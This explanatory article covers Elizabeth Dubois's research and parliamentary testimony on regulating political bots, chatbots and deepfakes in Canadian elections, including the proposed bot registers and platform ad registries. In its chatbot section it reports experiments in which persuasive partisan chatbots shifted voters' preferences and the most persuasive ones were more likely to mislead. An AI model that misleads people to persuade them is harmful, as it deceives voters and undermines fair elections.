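# Elizabeth Dubois on regulating AI, bots and deepfakes in Canadian elections

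## Who Elizabeth Dubois is and how she came to study political bots

Elizabeth Dubois is a communication scholar at the University of Ottawa who studies how people use digital media in politics. Since 2018 she has advised Canadian legislators on automated and AI-generated political messages. Much of that advice draws on her research on political bots, which are automated accounts that send or spread political messages on social media or messaging services. Some pass for people, others state that they are software, and a few do work that most voters would probably welcome.

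Elizabeth Dubois is an associate professor in the University of Ottawa's Department of Communication and holds a research chair in politics, communication and technology, according to her faculty profile, *Elizabeth Dubois*. She leads the Pol Comm Tech Lab, where political scientists, computer scientists and communication scholars work together. She earned her doctorate at Oxford and was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2022–2023. Her recent research also covers social media influencers. The University of Ottawa's *Le marketing politique et les élections au coeur d'un nouvel ouvrage collectif* describes *Marketing the Vote*, a collection she co-edited on the 2025 federal election.

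Her published work on bots began with a 2016 study, written with Heather Ford and Cornelius Puschmann, of @gccaedits, a watchdog bot that posts on Twitter whenever someone edits Wikipedia anonymously from a Government of Canada internet address. According to *Computational Propaganda in Canada* (McKelvey and Dubois, 2017), the study found that journalists wrote about the vandalism and partisan edits, although most of the edits were simple and useful. The number of edits also fell over time, which the study treated as a chilling effect. The bot made government more visible, but it may also have discouraged civil servants from improving Wikipedia. Based on this and later papers, the Pol Comm Tech Lab describes political bots as "neither necessarily good nor bad".

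### Who runs a federal election and who enforces the law

The Canada Elections Act governs only federal elections. Provinces and municipalities have their own election laws, and several of the best-known Canadian bots appeared in provincial campaigns. The Government of Canada's backgrounder *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) explains that the Canada Elections Act contains political financing rules, spending limits and reporting requirements. Parliament has updated it many times, most recently through the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which received royal assent on 18 June 2026.

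Two offices divide the work. Elections Canada, an independent agency that reports to Parliament, runs the vote and administers the financing rules. Its head, the Chief Electoral Officer, serves a single ten-year term; Stéphane Perrault has held the post since June 2018, according to Elections Canada's *Institutional structure*. Elections Canada does not investigate offences itself. It refers possible breaches to the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who also acts on complaints from the public and can open a case on her own initiative. Her tools run from an informal letter to criminal charges. The list of complaint categories in the Commissioner of Canada Elections' *About Us* now includes technology, with artificial intelligence, bots and deepfakes as examples. (A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.)

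In Canadian election law, a "third party" is a person or group other than a political party or candidate, such as a union or a non-profit, that campaigns in an election. The term does not refer to a minor political party.

### The robocalls of 2011 and the voter contact registry

Canada had already dealt with one kind of automated deception during the 2011 federal election, when voters reported calls, some recorded and some live, from people who claimed to represent Elections Canada and said that the voter's polling place had moved. Elections Canada received more than 40,000 messages and complaints about automated calls, according to the *Voter Contact Registry* (2016) from the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone services. That figure is not an estimate of how many fraudulent calls took place or how many people stayed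 home because of one.

The robocalls' effect on voting was hard to prove in court. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote* (2013) reviews a case in which eight voters from six electoral districts asked the Federal Court to annul the results in their districts. The judge found that the calls had not kept the applicants themselves from voting, and the results stood. Anyone who wants to show that bots changed an election faces a similar problem, usually with less evidence than a voter's memory of a phone call.

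Parliament responded with the Fair Elections Act of 2014, which put the CRTC in charge of a voter contact registry. The registry came into force on 2 August 2015, in time for that October's federal election. Anyone who calls voters with their own automatic dialling device must register within 48 hours of the first call. Calling services and anyone who hires them must register too. Candidates and parties whose own staff or volunteers make live calls are exempt, according to the CRTC's *Voter Contact Registry now open* (2025). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,500 per day for an individual and $15,000 per day for a corporation or group.

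The robocall registry records who hired whom, which gives investigators a place to start if a call turns out to be deceptive. It does not ban robocalls, and the CRTC does not approve scripts in advance. A rogue caller can fail to register, but that is itself an offence and may be much easier to prove than an intent to mislead. The registry covers telephone calls but not social media, a gap McKelvey and Dubois noticed when they suggested extending it to bots.

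### The 2017 study

Dubois wrote the study with Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal. It was for the Computational Propaganda project at the Oxford Internet Institute, which commissioned parallel studies of nine countries. Gorwa (2017) announced the study when it appeared on 19 June 2017. A year later, Dubois told a House of Commons committee that it was the first and, she believed, the only academically rigorous public report on political bots in Canada, according to speaking notes published by the University of Ottawa.

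Press coverage inflated the size of this study. BetaKit's *Canada must be proactive about policies that target political bots* credited Dubois and McKelvey with a team of 12 researchers in nine countries who had interviewed 65 experts. Those are the figures for the whole Oxford project. Woolley and Howard (2017), in *Computational Propaganda Worldwide*, break the evidence down by country, and Canada's share was 10 interviews and 3,001,493 tweets, from Twitter alone. (Even the project total is a little uncertain, since the interviews in their country table add up to 70.)

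McKelvey and Dubois collected the tweets between 1 September and 19 October 2015, the last seven weeks of the federal campaign, by searching for the hashtags #cdnpoli and #elxn42. They checked accounts that posted more than ten times a day by hand for signs of automation. They also searched newspaper coverage from 2016 and found 207 articles on bot-related subjects, of which only 29 dealt with political bots. They identified four types of bot from these sources, along with government records and the interviews.

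**Amplifier bots** make a message or account look more popular than it is. The study's earliest Canadian example comes from the 2012 Quebec election, when an automated account tweeted 150 times a day for a new provincial party, the Coalition Avenir Québec. A follower of the party built the bot, not the party itself. McKelvey and Dubois later identified the account as CAQBot in Policy Options' *Toward the responsible use of bots in politics* (2017) and put its output at 11,000 tweets. At 150 a day, that would take 73 days, about twice the length of the campaign, so either the bot sped up or the total includes tweets from outside the election period.

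For the 2015 federal election they found at least five accounts that resembled amplifier bots:

| Account | Tweets in sample | Of which retweets | Status in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| @StopHarperToday | 9,822 | 7,040 | Deleted |
| @MapleLeaks | 7,704 | 4,645 | Deleted |
| @hashtag_cdnpoli | 5,263 | 3,259 | Active |
| @FireDragonTroll | 4,789 | 3,336 | Suspended |
| @BeenHarperized | 4,551 | 2,724 | Active |

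Together the five bots produced about 1 per cent of the tweets in the sample, and roughly two-thirds of those were retweets. Three of the bots targeted Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister, but their motives are less clear. @MapleLeaks posted 490 tweets promoting its own website and 621 promoting its Facebook page, while @BeenHarperized linked to a site of copied news stories that McKelvey and Dubois thought its owner probably ran for advertising revenue.

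**Dampener bots** drown out or intimidate a speaker or message. Benjamin Perrin, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, commented on Twitter about a trending hashtag that celebrated Harper's resignation. Around noon he received one hostile reply, which had more than 1,000 likes and retweets by mid-afternoon. Perrin concluded that bots were responsible. Technically this was amplification, but McKelvey and Dubois class it as dampening because its apparent aim was to discourage Perrin from tweeting. Their account relies on Perrin's own newspaper article. UBC News' *Canada failing to grasp scale of social media 'bot' use in politics* (2018) misdates the attack to the 2015 election. Perrin's article is listed under 30 August 2016 in UBC News' *Archives by date* (2016), and the hashtag also points to a time after the campaign.

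The same type also includes a cruder technique, in which a network of hijacked computers floods a website with requests until the site goes down. The hacker collective Anonymous did this to federal government sites in 2015 to protest a surveillance bill.

Transparency bots publish information that helps people hold others to account. The main Canadian example is @gccaedits. By the end of May 2017, it had posted 8,879 tweets and had 8,145 followers, and its profile identified it as a bot.

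**Servant bots** do repetitive tasks. Journalists use them to watch government websites for changes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs one, Project Arachnid, which crawls the web for known images of child sexual abuse and sends takedown notices.

### What the study could not measure

McKelvey and Dubois open their paper by saying that bots were active in Canada and "maybe" influential. They could not trace any effect on the election to the five accounts from 2015. Their method could not settle whether bots had influence, because a count of tweets does not show who read them or whether anyone changed their vote. "At least five" is the number of bots that two researchers could identify by eye among very busy accounts on two hashtags, not an estimate of how common bots were. They would have missed a bot that posted eight times a day. They also looked only at Twitter, which 25 per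 cent of Canadians used in 2015, while 59 per cent used Facebook.

Later bot counts differed widely. The Conversation's *Scant evidence of active Twitter bots as Canadian election nears* reported 16 likely bots among active users of #cdnpoli before the 2019 election, but researchers using other detection methods found far higher numbers for the same campaign.

McKelvey and Dubois also lacked evidence of who was behind the bots and what they intended. During the 2017 British Columbia election, the analytics firm MentionMapp identified 280 bots that had retweeted one account hostile to the provincial premier. Each bot retweeted the account only once, and MentionMapp found only one tweet that anyone other than a bot had retweeted. McKelvey and Dubois could not say whether the account's owner had paid for the retweets or whether they came from a glitch in a commercial bot network. Similar uncertainty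 remained in August 2024, when bots on X (formerly Twitter) posted about a rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. In *August 3 Bot Activity on X Related to Rally in Kirkland Lake*, Bridgman, Hobson and colleagues (2024), including McKelvey and Dubois, found no evidence that a party or a foreign entity had used the network.

The case for worrying about bots in 2017 therefore rested more on what they could do than on documented damage. Dubois made a similar case to MPs in October 2018, in testimony available on openparliament.ca. She said new Canadians already vote at lower rates than lifelong residents, and bots could push this under-represented group further out of the electoral system by amplifying messages that discourage them from voting or dampening ones that encourage it. The concern was voter suppression, as in the robocall scandal, but her example was hypothetical.

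### Why useful bots complicate any rule

Banning political bots would be a mistake, because the study also found constructive ones, though a legislator who had read only about CAQBot and Perrin might reasonably want a ban. A ban on automated political accounts would also silence @gccaedits, and a loosely drafted one could cover the tools that reporters use to monitor government websites. The evidence for the benefits was fairly thin. Woolley and Howard, summarising the Canadian study, called the overall impact of its constructive bots uncertain. Still, McKelvey and Dubois had not found enough to justify destroying a public service in order to stop a nuisance.

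Writing the four types into law would not solve the problem either, because the same software can be judged acceptable or harmful. @hashtag_cdnpoli and @MapleLeaks were both amplifiers. The first retweeted political news and seems to have bothered nobody, while users complained that the second was repetitive and self-promoting. McKelvey and Dubois attribute the difference to Canadian political norms. The Facebook page of Kathleen Wynne, then premier of Ontario, automatically removed any post containing a word from a banned list. They class this as a servant bot that spares a politician constant abuse, but a commenter whose post was removed might well call it a dampener.

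Whether a bot is considered good or bad can also change over time. In 2017 McKelvey and Dubois cited chatbots that provide basic election information as an example of a good use. By November 2026 Perrault was warning MPs that voters are now more likely to ask AI agents for candidates' names or polling places than to consult Elections Canada's website, and that the agents' answers are sometimes wrong, according to The Canadian Press' *Elections chief issues warning about AI's influence on voters* (2026).

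The cases can be separated fairly well by whether people can see that an account is automated and who is behind it. In their *Policy Options* article, McKelvey and Dubois judged that a bot is unlikely to do harm if it broadcasts genuine party announcements and is openly tied to the party. This led them to favour disclosure, first through a code of conduct for parties.

### Public interventions, 2017 to 2026

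- **19 June 2017:** *Computational Propaganda in Canada*, with McKelvey.
- **23 November 2017:** *Toward the responsible use of bots in politics*, with McKelvey, in *Policy Options*.
- **7 June 2018:** testimony on Bill C-76, a bill to amend the Canada Elections Act; the official record is the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence* (2018).
- **2 October 2018:** testimony to the House of Commons ethics committee; the official record is the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2018).
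- **2019:** *New election laws are no match for the Internet*, with A. Reepschlager, in *Policy Options*.
- **1 February 2022:** public lecture, Pol Comm Tech Lab's *Political bots* (2022).
- **3 April 2023:** public panel, Pol Comm Tech Lab's *The Uses of AI in Canadian Politics* (2023).
- **2024:** *The Political Uses of AI in Canada*, by Bartleman and Dubois.
- **5 November 2026:** launch of a report, University of Ottawa's *Influence and Political Integrity*.
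- **3 December 2026:** public conversation with the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, University of Ottawa's *AI Beyond Tech*.

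## Disclosing and registering bots that contact voters

In an article, Dubois and McKelvey recommended a voluntary code on bots for political parties. Within a year, Dubois had moved to recommending a legal duty to register bots, which she did on her own before MPs at two committee hearings in 2018.

### A code of conduct for parties

In a November 2017 article in Policy Options, two years before the next federal election, McKelvey and Dubois asked Elections Canada to bring the parties and their data brokers together with academics and media literacy groups to work out a code of conduct for digital campaigning. Parties would agree to say publicly when they used political bots, so that outsiders could judge what the bots were doing.

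The code would also have covered voter scoring. Parties, or consultants they hire, use data about each voter to estimate how likely that person is to support the party and how likely they are to be persuaded. Campaigns use these scores to decide whom to contact. McKelvey and Dubois worried that this could push voters the parties ignore even further from the electoral process. They wanted parties to check their scores for race and gender bias. They also wanted Elections Canada or Measurement Canada, the agency that oversees scales and gas pumps, to be able to audit decisions about whom to contact.

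Parties had something to gain from disclosure. A bot can help a party without the party's knowledge, and a party that had disclosed its own bots could point to that list to show that an unexplained bot wasn't one of them. This works only if people believe the party, and the article gives some reasons not to. It describes a YouTube channel that a strategist ran for the Liberals in the 2007 Ontario election, which looked like the work of ordinary users. A party willing to disguise a YouTube channel might well leave its bots off a voluntary list.

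The parties do not seem to have agreed on a code before the 2019 election. During that campaign, McKelvey was still urging parties and platforms such as Twitter to adopt codes requiring them to disclose bots, according to Radio Canada International's *Beware of bot amplified social media trends warns Canadian expert* (2019). Dubois had already asked for legislation by then.

### From a code to a register

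On 7 June 2018 Dubois asked the House Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, which was studying Bill C-76, to add a requirement to register automated techniques for communicating with voters, including newer forms of AI. According to the transcript, she was concerned about voter suppression, including both obvious forms and subtler attempts to spread distrust or apathy, perhaps through a chatbot. In their 2017 study, she and McKelvey had already suggested extending the voter contact registry to bot services. Unlike the code, her 2018 proposal would make registration a legal duty, and its wording did not limit that duty to parties.

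Taken literally, her request was very broad, since a scheduled tweet is also an automated way of communicating with voters. She narrowed it on 2 October, when the Liberal MP Raj Saini asked whether bots should carry an identifier so that people would know what was targeting them. Dubois replied that she had meant only bots used to contact voters (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #118 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). She pointed out that the existing registry does not require a party to register every kind of communication with a person.

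Dubois did not discuss the identifier in that answer, but in her opening statement she had asked for clearer labels on automated accounts on social media and in messaging apps. A label would help voters as they read a message, while a register would mostly help people investigating it afterwards. She did not say who should add the label. The watchdog bot @gccaedits labels itself in its profile, but someone trying to deceive voters would presumably omit the label, so the platform would have to detect the automation.

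The committee's chair, Bob Zimmer, wondered about going further and ending anonymous accounts. Dubois had doubts (House of Commons of Canada, 2018). She said platforms would need proof that each user was a real person, such as a passport, and Facebook had just had a breach affecting 50 million accounts. She also cited an MIT researcher's review suggesting that removing anonymity would largely fail to solve hate speech and disinformation.

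### Why she said "register and not ban"

Dubois told the June committee that she had deliberately said "register and not ban". In her speaking notes, she explains that automated techniques have "valuable and legitimate uses" that should not necessarily be discouraged.

As her main example, Dubois told the ethics committee that almost every media organisation on Twitter used some automation to post a story on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram at the same time. That is technically a bot, and a platform that removed all automation would remove it too. Her 2017 article with McKelvey gives comparable examples for parties, such as a bot that posts announcements under the party's own name or one that answers voters' questions about the party's platform.

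Dubois used the term "cyborg" for accounts that post automatically some of the time and have a person typing at other times. Anyone enforcing a ban would have to decide whether such an account was a bot, and could easily end up silencing people who write many of their own posts.

These practical examples are the main evidence for her caution about restricting legitimate political speech. She did not argue in either hearing that bots have a right to free expression or that a ban would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Michael Pal, an election law professor at the University of Ottawa, brought up the Charter at the ethics committee hearing. Dubois did tell that committee that a democracy should not silence certain views, but she was answering a question about junk news and platforms. In the same answer, she called it unreasonable to expect citizens to sort true from false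 without support. Her phrase "should not necessarily be discouraged" leaves room to prohibit some uses of bots.

### A bot that sends voters to the wrong polling place

Dubois gave both committees the same example, a bot version of the robocall scandal in which automated accounts on Twitter or WhatsApp tell people to vote at the wrong polling place.

Suppose a campaign hires a Canadian firm to send these messages in one electoral district, and Parliament has extended the voter contact registry to cover them. If the rules for calls carried over, the firm and the campaign would both have to register, the firm within 48 hours of its first message. A voter finds the wrong building locked and complains. The investigator looks up the account in the register and finds the firm and its client. Without a register, she has an account name and whatever the platform is willing to tell her. (The firm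 would have to list its accounts for this to work, a detail that Dubois left open.)

The register would give investigators a set of names, and a simpler offence to charge if the firm had failed to register. It would not stop the message or show what it said. The deception would be illegal even without a register. rdnewsnow's *Elections Canada suggests voter contact registry for ‘bot’ users on social media* (2018) recounts that a court found a junior Conservative staffer guilty under the Canada Elections Act for his part in the misleading robocalls in Guelph, Ontario.

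The names could be very useful because campaigns often buy this work through several layers of contractors. Samantha Bradshaw, an Oxford researcher who testified alongside Dubois, described how a large communications firm wins the contract, passes part of it to a specialist and leaves the bots to freelancers. She said campaign finance laws require reporting only two levels down, so her team found it hard to trace a bot developer's work back to a party. A bot register that covered both suppliers and clients, as the robocall registry does, could record more of the chain if the people in it complied.

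Someone running WhatsApp accounts from another country would have little reason to register, since Canada would struggle to collect the fine. McKelvey and Dubois saw in 2017 that the voter contact registry already faced this problem with cheap calling services that operate globally, and they thought its success against rogue callers should guide any law on bots. In June 2018, Dubois called the bill's ban on foreign spending a good step but very hard to enforce without the platforms' help. An investigator could use the register to rule out declared campaigns, but it would not show whether an unregistered bot was foreign or belonged to someone in Canada who was breaking the rules.

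If a bot belongs to a volunteer rather than the campaign, as CAQBot did, the party could truthfully say under the voluntary code that it had not used a bot. Dubois's June proposal seems to cover volunteers, because it concerned anyone's use of automation. But volunteers may not know they have to register, and the robocall registry's penalty of $1,500 a day would be heavy for a hobbyist.

It is also unclear whether a bot like CAQBot, which posted publicly and did not message particular people, "contacts" voters. Dubois cannot have meant only private messages, since she named Twitter as a place where a wrong-polling-place bot might run, but she did not say which public posts count as contact. If ordinary public posts do not count, most of the amplifier bots that she and McKelvey found in the 2015 election would not have appeared on the register.

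Cyborg accounts, which are partly automated and partly run by a person, are harder still to write rules for. An account might post party news automatically all week, until its owner types in a false polling place by hand the night before the vote. A rule about automated messages would miss that post, while a rule about automated accounts would catch it but also cover anyone who schedules a few posts in advance. Telephone rules can separate recorded calls from live ones, but social media has no equally clear distinction. Dubois raised cyborg accounts as a reason not to remove all automation, and did not say how a register should treat them.

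### What Elections Canada considered and what Parliament passed

Elections Canada had considered a registry before Dubois asked MPs for one. An August 2017 discussion paper prepared for the agency suggested a registry where companies that build or supply bots for political clients or election campaigns would have to give details of their services. The paper became public in March 2018 through an Access to Information Act request, and rdnewsnow carried the Canadian Press story about it.

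The paper put the duty on suppliers, while Dubois spoke in June of registering the use of automated techniques. Her version reaches further, because a volunteer who writes a bot alone is not a company, and a party with its own programmers might not need a supplier. Dubois told the ethics committee that people with little technical skill can also build bots using other developers' tools. The maker of a general-purpose tool may not know that someone is using it in an election. However, a regulator would have fewer suppliers than users to watch.

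According to the press story, the paper speculated that a registry might encourage accountability practices and codes of conduct. McKelvey and Dubois had written almost exactly the same thing two months earlier, so Elections Canada had probably seen their study, though the story does not mention them. The Pol Comm Tech Lab says only that the bot research helped develop policy responses.

Elections Canada was a long way from adopting the idea. Much of the paper consisted of questions, including how the agency would detect disinformation about the voting process and what role it should play in preventing interference by malicious bots. A list of legitimate suppliers would do little about the other dangers that an official with the Commissioner of Canada Elections listed in a memo that September, such as bots that impersonate party donors, steal credit card details or crash the online voter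 registration system.

Bill C-76 became law in December 2018 without a bot register, though it did require a registry of political advertisements on large platforms. The bill was huge, and its summary in openparliament.ca's *Elections Modernization Act* includes a 50-day limit on election periods and changes to voter identification rules.

Parliament does not appear to have adopted a bot register since. The Strong and Free Elections Act of 2026 seems to rely more on prohibitions. The summary of the bill, as the Government of Canada introduced it, starts with new and modified bans on activities such as foreign influence, unauthorized use of a computer and false or misleading information about elections. Such bans may help to punish the person behind a bot that gives voters the wrong polling place, but investigators still have to find that person.

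### Chatbots in the 2025 election

The bots of 2015 mostly repeated or retweeted messages. A chatbot can argue with a voter and adapt to the replies, and there is now experimental evidence that this works. Hause Lin, a computational social scientist at MIT and a policy fellow at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, helped run the experiments and has since proposed rules for such chatbots. Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* (2026) describes an online experiment during the 2025 federal election in which Canadian voters each talked with a chatbot once, for 6 to 10 minutes. Some chatbots argued for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and others for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre.

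One in 11 voters who talked to a pro-Carney chatbot switched to him, and one in 13 switched to Poilievre after talking to a chatbot that favoured him. Lin puts the shift at about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for traditional television and digital advertising. (One in 11 is 9 per cent and one in 13 is just under 8, so "about 10" is slightly generous.)

The experiment measured changes in stated preferences, not in votes cast. Lin's brief does not give a rate for people who changed their minds without such a conversation. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and getting ordinary voters to spend six minutes with a party's chatbot may be much harder. The best evidence that the effect lasts comes from the United States, where about 30 per cent of it persisted for more than a month. Even if the effect in a real campaign were a fraction of what the experiment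 found, it could matter in a close district. The experiment is stronger evidence of influence than anyone had for the Twitter bots of 2015.

Lin also reports that the most persuasive chatbots were more likely to mislead. Chatbots were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information, and training them to persuade made them less accurate.

Under the rules Lin describes, online material normally counts as advertising only if someone pays to place it. A party can therefore put a persuasive chatbot on its own website without the notice of authorization that an advertisement needs. The cost still counts as an election expense if the party uses the chatbot during the campaign. Lin wants Elections Canada to treat paid distribution of a chatbot as advertising, for instance when a campaign pays another website to host it. Under Lin's proposals, campaigns would also itemise what they spend on building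 and running chatbots. A partisan chatbot would have to show during every conversation, year-round, that it is an AI system and who sponsors it.

That notice is close to the label that Dubois asked for in 2018, with the sponsor's name added. It would also cover chatbots on party websites, which her register of bots that contact voters might not include because the voter starts the conversation.

Lin proposes that sponsors keep their own records on chatbots during regulated periods, rather than register them, and hand the records over when Elections Canada or the Commissioner asks. The records would include where the chatbot runs, which AI service it uses, and written instructions on what it may promote and which claims it must not make. If a chatbot gave out the wrong polling place, a register could identify the sponsor, but the instructions would help an investigator determine whether the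 error was deliberate, since chatbots can make such errors without anyone intending it.

Lin's scheme would be no more effective than a register against a foreign operator, who could ignore the notices and keep no records. Lin acknowledges that anyone in the world can run a persuasive chatbot cheaply with openly available models. Volunteers would have more freedom than under Dubois's June proposal, because Lin would exempt individual voters who use chatbots non-commercially, along with news organisations and genuine academic research. Someone who built a modern CAQBot as a hobby would probably be exempt. Dubois has made no known public statement on Lin's proposals.

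## Platform duties and the definition of election advertising

Anyone investigating a deceptive bot will probably need help from the platform, which holds the account records and controls how widely a message spreads. In 2018, Dubois told two House of Commons committees that Canada could not count on platforms to regulate themselves, and she wanted Parliament to give them legal duties.

### Why voluntary measures were not enough

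Online advertisements are cheap and easy to aim at small groups, so a campaign can run hundreds of versions and take them down quickly. In June 2018 Dubois told the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that this made it hard to tell whether an advertiser had exceeded a spending limit, was foreign or had failed to register as a third party. Platforms had started building tools to show who was advertising, after having the same problem in the United States. Dubois thought the tools were useful, but they were voluntary and "could be changed at any moment".

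Dubois argued that platforms make decisions for an international business, and that those decisions may not suit a Canadian election, though she did not accuse the companies of bad faith. She said Facebook was taking steps because of public pressure rather than Canadian law, and might stop if other countries or commercial interests pushed it in another direction.

The version of Bill C-76 then before the committee prohibited platforms from knowingly selling election advertisements to foreign entities. Dubois thought it otherwise ignored their role in enforcing election law. Nathan Cullen, a New Democrat MP, pointed out that a newspaper advertisement had to name its funder, while a Facebook advertisement could reach selected voters and leave no public record. Dubois agreed that the same rules should apply online. She also wanted platforms to tell users when a campaign had bought an advertisement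 and why they were seeing it. When Cullen asked whether the bill was taking the opportunity to pressure Facebook, she said it was not.

### Audits, tests and design records

A list of advertisements records what campaigns bought, but not why an algorithm showed a voter one unpaid post rather than another. In October 2018 Dubois told the ethics committee that nobody outside Facebook or Google knew how the companies made these choices, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She said the common view that learning algorithms are impossible to explain may be true in a narrow technical sense, but that there are other ways to hold their makers to account.

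Dubois suggested regular audits of algorithms, similar to financial audits, and clearer testing, with data open to government or academics who could double-check the procedures. Companies would also document how they developed an algorithm, including what the team decided and why. If people in one city hardly ever saw posts about advance voting, the tests might show whether the company had checked for this, and the documentation might show that someone had decided to rank political posts lower.

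Samantha Bradshaw, the Oxford researcher, warned that a whole industry would try to game any algorithm that became too public. Dubois shared the concern but replied that published tests and a history of the team's decisions would let outsiders check a system without showing them how to get around it.

The new North American trade agreement, concluded a day or so before the hearing, was another possible obstacle. Michael Pal, the election law professor, had read its digital chapter only that morning. He thought it might rule out compulsory algorithmic transparency, except in criminal investigations, and make it harder to hold platforms liable for what users post. If he was right, it might be easier to require published tests and design histories than a full audit, since a company could provide them without handing over source code.

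### Responsibility for content

Dubois also told the ethics committee that platforms should be responsible for the content they allow. Bradshaw saw a danger in such laws. Germany's NetzDG law fines platforms that fail to remove illegal posts. A company that can be fined for leaving a post up, but not for deleting it, has a good reason to delete too much. Bradshaw said that soon after the law took effect, a platform removed racist comments by a member of a far-right party, but also satire and posts by people calling the comments racist.

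This is a serious objection to making platforms liable for content. It does not apply to Dubois's proposals for audits, published tests or advertising disclosure, because none of them requires a platform to delete anything.

How far it applies to her content proposal depends on what she meant by "responsible", which she did not define. She ended her opening statement by asking that platforms answer for the content they choose to allow "and the reasons for that", which might mean only that they must explain their decisions. In June she had distinguished borderline material from clear violations of election law, such as voter suppression. She said companies had managed to deal with spam and could start dealing with the obvious cases fairly quickly. A duty limited to those cases would threaten much less satire, though the German law also targeted illegal posts and still threatened satire.

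Dubois did not address the satire example when the committee's questions began. But she said at the same hearing that a democracy should not silence certain views, which suggests she had some sympathy with Bradshaw's concern.

### What Bill C-76 required of platforms

The final version of Bill C-76 made large platforms publish a registry of political advertisements. Dubois and others had asked for legally required transparency. Pal, for example, told the ethics committee that "people sitting in California" could cancel Facebook's voluntary archive at any point. There is no evidence that Dubois's testimony led to the change.

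The registry must contain a copy of each advertisement and the name of whoever authorized it, according to WILMap's *Elections Modernization Act, S.C. 2018, c. 31. / Canada Elections Act*, a summary from Stanford University. The duty applies to platforms above a size threshold, which the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000) sets at an average of 3 million visits a month from users in Canada for mainly English-language platforms. Platforms in other languages have their own thresholds. The rules took effect on 13 June 2019. A platform that does not comply may face an administrative fine or prosecution, and a conviction can lead to a fine or imprisonment, according to CTV News' *Online platforms warned of fines, charges if they don't comply*.

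The registry requirement dealt with Dubois's main complaint about advertising tools, because a large platform that sold political advertisements in Canada could no longer drop its registry at will. It could still stop selling them, as Google did before the 2019 election. The required contents also fell short of what Dubois had told Cullen she wanted, since voters cannot tell from a copy of an advertisement and a name why the advertiser targeted them. The registry rules did not require algorithm audits, published tests or design histories.

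### What counts as election advertising

The law's definition of an advertisement limits what a registry can cover. In January 2019, Dubois and Anna Reepschlager, then an undergraduate at the University of Ottawa, argued in Policy Options that the definition was too unclear for social media. Under the Canada Elections Act, election advertising means sending the public, "by any means" during an election, an "advertising message that promotes or opposes" a party or candidate. "Taking a position on an issue" linked to one of them can be enough. Dubois and Reepschlager objected that the definition assumes everyone agrees on what an "advertising message" is.

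Elections Canada treated an online message as election advertising only if it had a placement cost. Chris Roberts of the Canadian Labour Congress, who testified alongside Dubois in June 2018, described this as the cost of buying the advertising space. A social media post, an email or a page on the sender's own website did not qualify without such a cost. Roberts wanted Elections Canada to apply the same test before the election period, because unions use these channels to discuss issues with their members. The agency's guidance on the new registries was limited to paid advertising, according to *Elections Canada Releases Guidance on New Digital Registry Requirements* (2019), a summary by the law firm Cassels.

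The placement-cost test works well for television, where the price of an advertisement includes delivering it to people's homes. Reepschlager and Dubois pointed out that on social media, one person can post a message for free and someone else can pay to spread it. Dubois had already given the ethics committee several examples, including brand ambassadors, rented accounts with large followings and political bots. She said that paying for these comes "awfully close to advertising, under the spirit of the law".

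The article's other example was candidates' own accounts. Broadcasting rules take on-air personalities off the air if they run for office, but a candidate with a large online following can keep posting. The new law did not make clear whether self-promotion on these accounts was personal opinion or advertising, even on polling day. Reepschlager and Dubois wanted a clearer definition of advertising and rules on whether to limit candidates' accounts, at least during the blackout. With an election due that October, they suggested that the parties agree on a code of conduct in the meantime.

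Neither of the foreign examples they use as models fits candidates' accounts very well. The German ban they quote, on influencing voters during polling hours, applies only in the polling station and its immediate surroundings. Their English example is a code on what local authorities, not candidates, may publish.

### A free post and a paid botnet

Reepschlager and Dubois imagined a third party buying a botnet, a network of automated accounts, to amplify a candidate's post. Suppose a candidate posts "Vote for me on Monday" for free on Sunday evening. Without being asked, a union pays a company $15,000 to share the post through its botnet throughout polling day. The union has already spent $495,000 on television advertising, and its limit for the election period is about $500,000, the estimate for 2019 that Leslie Seidle of the Institute for Research on Public Policy gave MPs.

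The result depends on whether paying the botnet company counts as paying for advertising:

| Question | Only space bought from a platform counts | Any paid distribution counts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the shared post election advertising? | No | Yes |
| Does the $15,000 count towards the union's limit? | Not as advertising | Yes, and the union is $10,000 over |
| Does sharing it on Monday break the blackout? | No | Probably |
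| Does it appear in the platform's registry? | No | Probably not, because the platform sold nothing |

The statute's wording could support either reading. Transmission "by any means" seems broad enough to cover a botnet, but Elections Canada's test suggests that it would not be covered. Reepschlager and Dubois concluded only that it was uncertain whether paid dissemination would count towards the limits.

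The spending limit may be less of a problem than Reepschlager and Dubois suggested. Seidle explained that Bill C-76 extended third-party limits beyond advertising to "partisan activities", and the union's payment might count as one of those, a possibility they did not discuss. Counting it that way would not help with the blackout, which applies only to election advertising. The blackout is meant to let people vote with "approximately the same information", and a botnet that promotes one candidate all day could undermine that whether or not the post is legally an advertisement.

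Blackouts had already caused some confusion in the 2018 Ontario election, when the Progressive Conservatives took down their sponsored online advertisements for the blackout period and the other three major parties left theirs up. Those were ordinary paid advertisements under provincial law, so the botnet case would presumably be harder.

A clearer definition would settle whether the union had broken the law, but someone would still have to find out about the payment. The platform might see only a sudden burst of shares, and the candidate might not know about the payment at all. The bot register that Dubois proposed could help if it covered public posts and the company or the union registered.

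### The objection to limits on third parties

A broader definition would bring more third-party spending under limits that Cara Zwibel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association already considered unjustified. Zwibel, who spoke right after Dubois in June 2018, thought the Supreme Court majority was wrong to uphold the limits, six to three, in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). The dissenting judges had noted that the national limit would not pay for a one-day, full-page advertisement in national newspapers. Zwibel wanted evidence for the existing limits, not necessarily higher ones, and suggested that an independent body might set them instead of MPs, who benefit from restricting their critics.

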